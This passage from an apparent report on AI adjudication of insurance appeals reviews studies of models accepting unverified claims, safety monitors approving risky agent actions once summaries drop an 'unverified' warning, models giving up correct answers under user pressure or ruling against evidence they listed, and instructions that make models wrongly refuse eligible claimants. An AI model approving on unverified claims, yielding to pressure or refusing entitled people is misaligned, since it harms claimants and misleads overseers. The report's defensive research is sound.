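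The study also has wider limits. Language models wrote the requests and the messages, and the 130 requests came from only ten sets of rules. Each request lacked exactly one item, which is when a single false claim is most useful. The reviewer had to approve or refuse, so it could not answer "I have attached the receipt" by asking where the receipt was, which is the right response.

### Warning the model

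Yao and colleagues suspected that models treat a later message as newer than the fact sheet, so that "none on file" begins to look out of date. They tested this by ending the last message with a line stating that someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged. With that line, the gap between a separate message and a second note remained significant only for Seed with reasoning. The models still made some wrong approvals. DeepSeek without reasoning accepted the separate message 42.0% of the time, down from 74.5%. The line did little harm to people who deserved approval, as the models still approved them in 208 of 210 decisions. But an operator can honestly use the line only if its software rechecks the records after each message.

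The instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified was more effective for three of the four model families (last column of the table). It was much less effective when the reviewer had first sent a reply promising to consider any additional information. After that reply, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of the requests despite the instruction. People who appeal deserve to know that someone will look at what they send, so the operator should still acknowledge the appeal. It can send the acknowledgment with ordinary software and leave it out of the text the deciding model reads.

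The instruction also caused some wrong refusals. In one check the researchers moved the customer's fact into the verified fact sheet, which made every request eligible. Haiku without reasoning approved 86.2% of these requests normally and 76.7% with the instruction. With reasoning, its approvals fell from 93.1% to 86.2%, a drop that could just about be due to chance. The other models changed by 3.4 points or less. For Haiku without reasoning, the instruction cut approvals of unverified claims from 44.0% to 0.9% but led it to refuse about ten more eligible people in every hundred. Most insurers would probably accept that trade, though the people refused would not, and an operator that counted only wrong approvals would miss these refusals.

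The instruction reduced Haiku's approvals more when the confirmation came as a message in the conversation, under a heading that called it an update to the verified fact sheet. With reasoning, Haiku approved 75.0% of these requests under the instruction and 97.0% without it. The extra refusals seem reasonable, since a customer could type the same heading. The operator should put confirmed facts where customers can't write, so that the model doesn't have to infer who wrote them.

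### How a label gets lost

Many systems pass a case through several models before anyone decides it. Allianz's Australian claims system has seven agents, for example. Each time one model summarises the case for another, it can drop the words that show a claim is unverified.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested how AI safety monitors respond when a note omits the source of a claim and the warning that it is unverified. Eleven models each read a note about an action, such as paying a customer a $480 refund, and decided whether an AI agent was allowed to take it. One version of the note began with "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed the claim of permission to another agent. The other said only that the action was authorised. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the risky actions with the first version and 98% with the second, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 6% to about 99%. Other monitors ignored the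 warning. Mistral-7B, for example, approved every risky action in both versions.

Ordinary summaries can drop the warning from the full note even when nobody intends to deceive. Five models that wrote summaries lost the warning entirely in 10–13% of cases, and models that compressed the note for long-term memory lost it in 36–90%. Hu then ran the chain of summary, memory note and decision with three monitors, and approvals of risky actions rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%.

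A more careful summariser kept some form of the warning 98% of the time, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state first that the action was authorised and mention only at the end that verification was not available, so the reader could easily miss what the caveat referred to. Naming the source of the claim was not enough either. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note called the claim "requester-reported" but only 16% when the note called it unverified.

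The monitors that heeded the warning did not always use it well. With the warning in place, Qwen2.5-14B also refused every harmless request in the chain, so it had become more cautious overall rather than better at telling which requests were harmless. Adding an instruction to require verified permission helped two Qwen models, but it made a smaller one worse and caused Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of these models are small and old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a current system, but even a more capable model can't use a fact that its summary omits.

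Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to each claim, so that the status doesn't depend on how a model phrases its summary. For an insurer, this could be a database field next to each statement, which the software copies unchanged from one stage to the next. Hu did not build such a system, so the evidence for the recommendation is that the alternatives failed.

The field is also only as reliable as whatever fills it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe how weakly supported claims gain standing when they pass through a trusted part of the system. An insurer might have a tool called "receipt checker" that only asks a second language model whether the receipt looks real. If the insurer records that model's answer as "verified", it is treating a guess as a confirmed fact.

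### Forged documents

A document is stronger evidence than a statement that the document exists, but perhaps not by as much as it used to be. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that insurers, banks and employers accept pictures of documents in place of the originals. Image models can now fabricate those pictures.

Suppose that 70% of honest claimants attach a receipt and 7% of dishonest ones attach a forgery. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an unchecked receipt raises the chance that a claimant is honest from 20% to 71%. If better tools lead 35% of dishonest claimants to attach a forgery, the ratio falls to 2 and the same receipt raises the chance only to 33%. The shop's confirmation keeps its value, because a more convincing forgery does not change the shop's sales records.

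Insurers report more of this kind of fraud, but their totals don't show how much. British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims worth £1.34 billion in 2025, according to industry figures in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026). The value rose by 14% while the number of claims fell by 2.7%. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports that the company found 4,359 bogus claims worth £109.3 million in the 12 months to November 2026, a record for the company. These figures cover every kind of fraud, from staged crashes to inflated repair bills, but include only what the insurers detected.

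Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of motor claims with AI-generated pictures of accidents and damage. Admiral has seen the same damaged car submitted twice with different number plates, according to autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*. *How to tackle increasing AI fraud in insurance using blockchain* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a man in the Netherlands who backed several travel claims with convincing but fake invoices, hospital discharge summaries and stamped doctors' notes. Such documents may fool an experienced claims handler, but the hospital would know whether it had treated the man.

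Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 300 American claims managers, 99% of whom had come across manipulated or AI-altered documents. Only 32% were very confident that they could spot deepfakes, and 35% said that their detection tools raised too many false alarms. Verisk sells anti-fraud tools and so benefits if insurers worry about fraud, although the finding about false alarms is unlikely to help it sell them.

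False alarms become a serious problem when most documents are genuine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 receipts are forged, and a detector catches 80% of the forgeries but also flags 5% of the genuine receipts. It will flag 16 forgeries and 49 genuine receipts, so about three out of four people it flags are honest. Some of them may have edited the picture for innocent reasons. In Verisk's parallel survey of 1,000 consumers, 52% thought it acceptable to adjust the brightness or contrast of a photo to make damage easier to see. A flag is therefore a good reason to call the shop, but not to refuse the claim.

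### Noticing a forgery is not enough

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a forgery also ignore it, using four small open models that interpret medical images. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about real scans, such as whether both kidneys were visible. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten messages. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription that gave the wrong diagnosis.

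The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers across conversations with and without the forged prescription. When the user claimed no special authority, the forgery raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. But when the user cited specialists, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7% to 50.9%, apparently because the suspicious document prompted that model to re-examine the scan.

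In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription as evidence and still gave the correct answer, but in 40% of them it later switched to the wrong one. Sometimes a model rejected the prescription and switched to the wrong answer in the same reply. One model answered "No" to the question about the kidneys, then explained that the prescription was a fictional placeholder and that the scan clearly showed both kidneys. Telling the models in advance that all the documents were synthetic helped Qwen3-VL-8B in some tests, but with that warning Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave in to the prescription even more often when the user simply insisted.

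Larger models may do better, and a realistic forgery might well do more damage than this one. But the results are a reason not to judge an adjudicator by its explanation, because a written decision can correctly dismiss a forged receipt and still pay the claim. If the model has to list the evidence behind each finding, software can catch that contradiction by rejecting any decision that relies on an item not marked as verified.

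### From the appellant's letter to the verified record

The safest arrangement is to verify new evidence before the deciding model sees it. Yao and colleagues also advise checking new evidence before adding it to the fact sheet. An insurer could do this in four steps.

1. **Receive.** Software logs the letter and its attachments. A language model splits the letter into factual claims and arguments, and every factual claim starts out as unverified. If the policyholder mentions a receipt but has not attached one, the system asks for it.
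2. **Authenticate.** Someone, or a program with access to the right records, asks a source that the policyholder does not control. The question should be narrow: did the shop sell a laptop with this serial number to this person, and when? The insurer must find the shop's contact details for itself, because a forger can print an accomplice's phone number on a fake receipt.
3. **Enter in the verified record.** The record states what the source confirmed, who checked it and when. Neither the policyholder nor the model that decides the claim can edit it.
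4. **Decide.** The model applies the policy to the updated record. Only facts that someone has verified can satisfy a condition.

After an appeal about the laptop, part of the record might look like this:

| Statement | Where it came from | Result of the check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policyholder bought this laptop | Order number in the appeal | The shop found the sale under the policyholder's name | Verified |
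| The laptop cost £1,400 | Appeal letter | The shop's records show £1,150 | Contradicted |
| The policyholder also has a paper receipt | Appeal letter | Nobody has seen it | Unverified |

The insurer should pay this claim based on the shop's price. The sale is confirmed despite the wrong price, but that doesn't prove the rest of the letter is true. People misremember prices, but they also inflate them, and Aviva rejects entire claims when it finds that kind of fraud. Because so much depends on intent, a person should decide whether the £250 was a lie.

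The reviewer can skip the second step for arguments. If the policyholder writes that the policy also accepts a manufacturer's registration, the reviewer can check that against the policy without calling anybody. But many arguments also include factual claims. "The registration I sent in May meets your definition" is partly an argument about the definition and partly a claim about what arrived in May, which the insurer has to check against its own records.

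None of these studies tested the whole process, but Yao and colleagues tested something close to the last two steps. When they placed the confirmed fact in the fact sheet, the models approved between 86.2% and 100% of the requests, depending on the setting. DeepSeek and Luna approved them all. Luna had accepted the same facts only 19.6% of the time when they appeared as unverified notes in a new request, so a confirmed record was most of what it needed to decide correctly. If the deciding model never sees the customer's unverified claims, the operator may also be able to drop the instruction that made Haiku refuse eligible people.

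Checking takes time and money, and for a freezer full of spoiled food it might cost more than the claim. An insurer can sensibly pay very small claims on the customer's word and check a random sample. It should write the size limit for these claims into its rules, so that the limit applies to every customer, not only those who happen to mention a receipt in a second message.

### True claims that nobody can document

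Some honest people will fail every check. They may have bought a laptop with cash at a market, received it as a present, or lost the receipt when a pipe burst. The shop may have closed or may never answer. An adjudicator can accurately record these cases as "not verified", but it should not treat the failed checks as signs of dishonesty.

Bayes' rule shows how a missing receipt can be quite strong evidence against one customer and almost no evidence against another. Suppose 90% of honest people who buy from large shops can get a record of the sale, and 5% of dishonest claimants produce something that passes. For a claimant who produces nothing, the likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 95%, or about 0.11, so a 20% chance that the claimant is honest drops to under 3%. Among people who bought second-hand for cash, perhaps only 20% of the honest ones can get a record. The ratio is then 80% ÷ 95%, or 0.84,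 and the chance falls only to 17%.

A 17% chance is still low and the policy still requires proof, so the insurer doesn't have to pay the cash buyer. But it should look for other proof before refusing. The manufacturer may have registered the laptop, a bank statement may show a withdrawal or transfer on the right day, and a repair shop may have recorded the serial number. The insurer can often get these records more easily than the customer can, so it should help collect them, as the VA does for veterans who file supplemental claims.

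Several weak records can also add up to strong evidence. Three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27 and raise a 20% chance to 87%, but only if they are independent. Letters from three relatives who all heard about the laptop from the policyholder are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. An insurer that wants to accept combinations of independent records needs a rule that permits them, because otherwise the adjudicator is again deciding by how appealing a story is.

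Forgery will probably make claiming harder for people without receipts. In Verisk's survey, 45% of claims managers expected stricter demands for documents or proof of loss within three to five years. Those demands are harder to meet for someone who furnished a flat from street markets than for someone who kept invoices. Consumers seem aware of the danger, as 36% said one of their main worries was having a genuine claim refused because documents were wrongly flagged.

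The two reversal rates do not measure this harm. A sound appeal is defined as one with verified evidence or a correct argument, so an adjudicator could grant every sound appeal and still turn away everyone who was telling the truth but could not prove it. Operators should therefore count appeals that failed because nobody could verify a claim separately from those that failed because a source contradicted it, and record what was missing each time. If hundreds of refusals involve second-hand goods or shops that never reply, the insurer can widen its list of accepted proof.

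## Deciding the case again

Once the shop has confirmed the laptop sale, the new decision is easy, because the record now contains the proof of purchase the policy requires. Appeals that depend on argument are harder. Suppose the insurer had refused the claim because the policy requires "reasonable care" and the laptop stood on the floor under a pipe that had dripped for a week. The policyholder answers that they had reported the drip to the landlord and had no reason to expect a burst. Nobody disputes the facts, but a reviewer has to weigh them again.

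The easiest way to decide the case again is to add the appeal to the conversation in which the model refused the claim and ask for another answer. This is a bad method for most models, because the verdict then depends partly on where the argument appears.

### The same argument as a reply and as an alternative

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions with known answers. They then showed each model another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one set-up, this reasoning came as the user's reply. In the other, the model saw the question, its original answer and the rival answer in a single message, and picked the more accurate of the two. The rival answer was correct whenever the model's own answer was wrong, which was about half the time.

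The table shows how often models adopted the rival answer. The averages cover all eight models.

| Model | Wrong rival, as a reply | Wrong rival, side by side | Correct rival, as a reply | Correct rival, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
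| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a reply, although for DeepSeek-V3 the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often.

Setting the answers side by side cut the acceptance rate by 14 percentage points for wrong challenges and by 11 for correct ones. The gap between the two rates therefore grew only from about 21 points to about 25. Most of the effect came from the models becoming less likely to accept any challenge, and only a little came from better judgement.

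Side-by-side comparison is still far from good enough. If a judge starts out right 90% of the time and every answer is challenged, the formula for the change in accuracy gives a final accuracy of 56% with the average rates for replies and 68% with those for side-by-side comparison. Real losses should be smaller, because the experiment used only questions on which models disagreed, and such questions tend to be hard. The models tested are also older. Even so, the estimated losses are a reason to treat the side-by-side layout as one protection among several.

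### Whether the reviewer should see the first decision

An operator could give the appeal to a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. This helped in Yao and colleagues' experiment on unverified receipts, where the same false claim succeeded less often in a new request than in a reply to a refusal. For legal arguments, the effect depends heavily on the model.

Suttle and Lillis first had models decide appeal cases from the facts alone. They then presented an argument for the losing side. Some trials contained only the facts and the argument, while others also contained the model's earlier decision, with the argument as the user's reply to it. The table gives the share of trials in which the outcome differed from the first decision.

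| Judge | Argument alone | Own decision, then the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% |

Seeing their own earlier verdict made the Claude models far more likely to change it, while the GPT and DeepSeek models became more likely to keep theirs. These cases have no agreed answer, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. However, whether a model can see its earlier verdict has nothing to do with who should win, and seeing it led Claude Sonnet to change the result in about 44 more cases out of every 100.

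*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) suggests how one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. The researchers asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude, then passed on advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. They left the first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

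When advice disagreed with its answer, the main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed that answer in 85.0% of cases if the answer was hidden from it, but in 39.2% if the answer was visible. Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence, although this gave it no new information. Yet opposing advice reduced its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted, while supporting advice had almost exactly the warranted effect.

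Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and a second model with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds that the first model is right fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7, so it should now be 63% sure and keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would be 37% sure and would switch. Gemma was even swayed by advice no better than a coin toss. When its own answer was hidden and it had been less than about 77% confident, it usually switched to the answer of an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice.

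Kumaran and colleagues also planted wrong answers in an easy task, identifying which of two numbers was even. Gemma dropped the planted answer 74.5% of the time on average, so it wasn't just copying what it saw, but it kept an obviously wrong answer in the remaining cases. A reviewer that inherits a refusal may likewise uphold it when it is obviously wrong.

The safer default is therefore to give the reviewer the rules, the verified record and the question in dispute, and to hide both the conversation and the first verdict. This is meant to remove an influence that is unrelated to the merits and pushes different models in different directions. It won't make every model firmer, since GPT-5.1 changed its decision more often when it couldn't see its earlier verdict.

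A reviewer can even apply deferential review without seeing the first decision. It could state the range of marks that a reasonable examiner might give an essay, and ordinary software could then check whether the original mark falls within that range. The range would have to match the spread of marks among trained examiners, and nobody appears to have tested this method on appeals.

### Giving both sides an equal advocate

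A fresh reviewer that reads only the appeal sees only one side of the case. In the test with the argument alone, the DeepSeek and Qwen models changed 72–93% of their decisions. The same might happen if an insurer sent a refused customer's letter to a new copy of such a model. The reviewer also needs to see the best case for the refusal, although one side may then simply argue better than the other.

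Suttle and Lillis measured how much that matters using 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, covering large and small models at various reasoning settings, then decided cases after reading one argument for each party, each written by a different advocate. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of advocacy, each advocate would have won about half the time.

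All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates, who won between 58% and 70% of the time across all pairings, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won between 63% and just over 90% of its cases against GPT-4o, the weakest.

That could be a virtue if the stronger advocates won by finding better legal points. The researchers tried several ways of separating content from form, and the results were only suggestive:

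- They gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should help a weak advocate whose problem is a lack of good points. The advantage of the stronger advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by enough to rule out chance.
- They had an advocate with the summary argue against the same model without it. The better-informed version won more often in all eight comparisons, with between 51% and 68% of cases, but only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.
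- They asked two law graduates to pick the more persuasive of two arguments. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges had, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest.

So better content seems to help a little, but the AI judges also respond to something that these two lawyers didn't value. One possibility is the number of arguments. All four Qwen set-ups favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

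In an appeal, an insurer may defend its refusal with a polished legal argument while the customer sends four lines typed on a phone. An operator could reduce this imbalance by having one model state both cases, at similar length and from the same record. Nobody has shown that this removes the advantage of better advocacy, but it should remove the part that comes from better writing.

### Swapping the order

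One side's case has to come first, even when the advocates are equal. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the fewest results, at 11%, and the larger Claude and GPT models changed 14–18%.

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the worst judge. It changed 58% of results, whereas tossing a coin for each trial would have changed about 50%. It could hardly tell the arguments apart, so stronger advocates gained less from it than from almost any other judge, and this had made it look like one of the most independent. A developer who measures only resistance to advocacy could easily mistake this weakness for independence and choose the model.

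Three judges systematically favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the party presented second. An operator can't correct for order effects by always putting the appellant first, because the favoured position varies between models and most order effects weren't a consistent preference for either position.

Running each appeal in both orders is a better remedy. If both runs favour the same side, that side wins, and if they disagree, the case goes to another reviewer. With a judge that changes 15% of results when the order is swapped, 150 of every 1,000 appeals would need another reviewer. The operator should not keep the first decision by default in those cases, since a sound appeal could fail only because the model judged it wrongly in one order. The experiment measured how often the two orders disagree but did not test whether requiring agreement improves decisions.

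### Rewriting the appeal as numbered claims

A further protection is to rewrite the appeal in neutral language before the reviewer reads it. An angry letter about proof of purchase might become:

1. The policy accepts a manufacturer's registration as proof of purchase.
2. The file contains a registration in the policyholder's name.

The reviewer can check the first claim against the policy and the second against the record. The insults, the threat of bad reviews, and any advantage from elegant prose are gone.

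Nobody seems to have tested this on appeals. The closest evidence comes from Kim and Khashabi, who varied the wording of challenges that gave an answer but no reasons. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", models switched to C 84.5% of the time. When a formal message presented the same answer for assessment, they switched 24.1% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of tone, because the formal message also included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account.

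The formal wording made models less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. They gave up 16.4% of their right answers instead of 75.7%, but they corrected only 31.7% of their wrong answers instead of 92.9%. The gap between the two rates narrowed only slightly, from 17.1 points to 15.2. That isn't surprising. Neutral wording can take away the force of an assertion, but a model needs reasons or evidence to judge whether the assertion is right, and a bare answer provides neither.

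Showing models the reasoning behind a rival answer also carries risks. With formal wording, models adopted a wrong rival answer 16.4% of the time when they saw only the answer, 34.3% when they saw about half of the reasoning and 45.2% when they saw all of it. They responded somewhat to the quality of the reasoning. When another model scored the reasoning on a 25-point scale, successful challenges scored 0.9 points higher than the original answers on average, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower. But the scores of the two groups overlapped widely.

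The rewriting model should therefore not add reasons that the appellant didn't give, because they might make a complaint with little substance persuasive. The model may also leave out something important, as Hu's summarising models did with warnings that a claim was unverified. Each numbered claim should point to the passage it came from, and the appellant should see the list before the reviewer does. A rewrite could help or harm people who write badly more than anyone else, so they especially need the chance to correct it.

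### Making the reviewer name the error

The rule that an AI reviewer must name the mistaken finding before reversing a decision works only if what the model writes down determines what it decides, and often it doesn't.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims and evidence that professional fact-checkers had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The dataset gives "conflicting" as the right answer for 150 of the claims, including one that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted that claim for healthy people but included a qualification about long use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

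In one version of the test, the models had to list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. The table shows how many times they still chose one side when the claims conflicted.

| Judge | Chose a side without listing | Chose a side after listing | Had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
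| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence helped three of the four models. But GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 ruled against evidence they had just written down in about two-thirds of their remaining errors. Most of the strongest judge's improvement came with a new tendency to call one-sided evidence conflicting. The counts depend on the dataset's labels, which independent reviewers have not confirmed, and some of the claims may deserve a definite answer after all.

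A model that can list the evidence against its verdict and ignore it can presumably also name an error that does not justify a reversal. Software has to enforce the connection. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a procedure that does something close to this, which they call a Tribunal. It reaches a verdict in four steps:

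1. Two roles, an advocate and a challenger, independently propose findings about a claim and support each with a quotation from the evidence.
2. Software checks that every quotation exists.
3. An auditing model decides what each quotation establishes, without knowing who proposed it or which way it was supposed to point. Software admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's.
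4. Software derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The researchers tested the Tribunal on 300 claims with a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. A single call to the model gave the right verdict on 186 claims. The Tribunal got only 164 right, mainly because it abstained on 132. When it was used as a second reviewer, with its verdict replacing the first one only if it had reached a decision, the total rose to 195.

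This is a useful model of an appeal in which nobody submits new evidence. The Tribunal corrected 16 of the 114 wrong verdicts (14%) and changed 7 of the 186 right verdicts to wrong ones (3.8%). At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 79% of first decisions were right. If an adjudicator were right 95% of the time, having the Tribunal review all its decisions would make them less accurate overall. Letting the Tribunal review only decisions that people appeal should help, because a larger share of those are likely to be wrong.

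Requiring quoted findings thus gave considerable protection against wrong changes, but the reviewer missed 86% of the mistakes. In a real appeal, the appellant would point to the suspected error, which might help the reviewer find it. The experiment had no appellants and no pressure, so it tested the record-keeping that a duty to name the error would require, but not how that duty would work in an appeal.

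Developers who want to improve such a system should probably start with the auditor, because the verdicts depended mostly on which model audited the findings and hardly at all on which models proposed them. But using a larger auditor, or one from another company, didn't make the Tribunal's decisions more reliable. They were right 77–81% of the time in every combination.

### What a panel adds

An operator can also combine the answers of several reviewers, most simply by having one model read the case several times. Pavlíček and colleagues had their small model judge each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, ten more than a single reading and one more than using the Tribunal as second reviewer, which took similar resources. Repetition is therefore a strong alternative to an elaborate procedure if the aim is only to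 average out the effects of order.

Repetition can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, so operators often combine different models. The gain depends on how independent their errors are. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, use a standard formula for this:

effective number of judges = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *c*),

where *N* is the number of judges and *c* is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always succeed and fail together. Among 13 open models that scored chatbot answers, the correlation was about 0.5.

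| Judges on the panel | Effective number if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 21 | 1.9 |

A panel of any size would be worth no more than two independent judges. In the experiments, accuracy improved sharply up to three judges and then levelled off. An operator who buys a panel of nine is therefore paying mostly for repeated opinions.

The method of combining the answers also matters. Suppose three models mark an essay 14, 15 and 0, where the zero is how the software recorded an unreadable answer. The average is 9.7, and the student fails because of a technical fault. The median, the middle mark, is 14. Acharya and colleagues recommend a version of the median for judges that give several scores at once, such as accuracy and clarity. It picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extreme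 values, the typical error of a three-model panel was 1.18 points with this method and about 1.45 with the average, on a five-point scale. When no scores were corrupted, the method was only slightly less accurate than the average. They tested scoring rather than appeals, and no median helps if most of the panel shares the same bias.

Majority votes can also overrule the one judge who noticed a problem. In the three-model panel that Xu tested, 27 of the wrong one-sided verdicts had a complete set of votes, and in 13 of those the outvoted judge had refused to choose a side. When Xu let a single vote for "conflicting" block a one-sided verdict, one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on clear-cut claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

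Appeals allow a compromise between majority voting and giving every reviewer a veto. If one reviewer finds that the first adjudicator overlooked a registration in the file, two colleagues who also missed it shouldn't be able to outvote that finding. Software can look for the document and return the case to the panel with the passage marked. Judgement calls, such as whether someone took reasonable care, can't be looked up, so a vote makes more sense for them, and a split panel is a good reason to send the case to a person.

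### Adding up arguments

When a case depends on several considerations, the reviewer also needs a way to combine them. Usually the model does this inside its answer, where nobody can see how much weight it gave each point. An argument graph makes the weights visible. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman et al., 2024), a language model generates arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final score.

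The formula first combines all the supporting arguments, with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, into a single support figure:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

It combines the attacking arguments into a figure *A* in the same way. Either figure is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. If *b* is the score of the claim before anyone argues about it, then

- final score = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack
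- final score = *b* − *b* × (*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger.

Arguments can have supporters and attackers of their own, in which case the calculation starts with the outermost ones and works inwards.

Suppose the claim that the policyholder took reasonable care of the laptop starts with a score of 0.3. The only argument in favour, that the policyholder reported the drip to the landlord, has a strength of 0.8, so the final score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the insurer adds an attacking argument of strength 0.5, that the laptop could easily have stood somewhere else, the score drops to 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.51.

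The policyholder can now see which point weakened the claim and dispute that point, for example by showing that the flat had no other dry place for a desk. Freedman and colleagues proved that such corrections have sensible effects under DF-QuAD. For instance, strengthening a point in the claim's favour can never lower the claim's final score. This transparency may reduce accuracy somewhat. In four tests with two small models, the best argument graphs were between one and five percentage points less accurate than the best simpler method.

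The formula is vulnerable to repetition, though. If the report to the landlord appears in the graph twice, support rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the final score rises from 0.86 to about 0.97, although the policyholder has said nothing new. Many weak arguments, which an appellant with a chatbot can produce in seconds, can also beat a strong one. Five supporters with a strength of only 0.3 give a final score of 0.88, slightly more than the 0.86 from a single argument with a strength of 0.8.

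The system must therefore merge duplicates before it calculates anything. Removing identical sentences is not enough, because "I told the landlord" and "the owner of the building knew about the leak" may describe the same phone call. One solution is to make every argument cite the item in the verified record it relies on, and to have a model check whether arguments that cite the same item make the same point. The system should not merge these arguments automatically, because a plumber's report could show both that the drip was slow and that the policyholder had put a bucket under it, which are separate reasons to find that the policyholder took care.

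A language model still assigns the strengths, so it may score a well-written argument too highly, and the precise arithmetic can then make a poor judgement look objective. Argument graphs are also the wrong tool for strict conditions such as proof of purchase, which no score can satisfy.

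## Repeated appeals and the price of asking

Giving every appeal to a fresh reviewer with no record of earlier attempts also means that the policyholder in the laptop claim can send the same weak appeal again and get another chance. Each new attempt makes it more likely that one of the reviewers will accept it.

### How repetition wins without persuading anyone

An AI judge can reach different verdicts on the same case, because the software chooses each fragment of the answer partly at random and because small changes in wording affect the result. Suppose each fresh submission of an unsound appeal succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. The chance that *n* submissions all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

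chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

At a pressure reversal rate of 5%, someone who appeals ten times has a 40% chance of winning at least once, although the tenth appeal is no more persuasive than the first. This is easy to miss in a test that counts each appeal separately, where 5% looks good. To keep the chance over ten appeals at 5%, the operator needs a rate of about 0.5% per appeal.

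The formula gives the worst case for a given average success rate. Suppose nine in ten unsound appeals never succeed and the tenth has a 50% chance on each try. The average is still 5% per try, but only about 10% of these appeals succeed within ten tries, because repetition helps only the ones that have a chance. An operator can measure the problem by submitting each test appeal ten times.

Repeated appeals within one conversation are less independent, because the model reads its earlier refusals along with the new message. In Meta's study, mild doubt changed 14% of two-label verdicts at the first challenge. Ten independent challenges of that strength would have changed 78%, but the ten actual challenges changed 27%. Hiding the conversation from the reviewer stops an appellant from building up pressure over several messages, but it also makes each new attempt more like an independent chance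 of success.

### Reusing the earlier result

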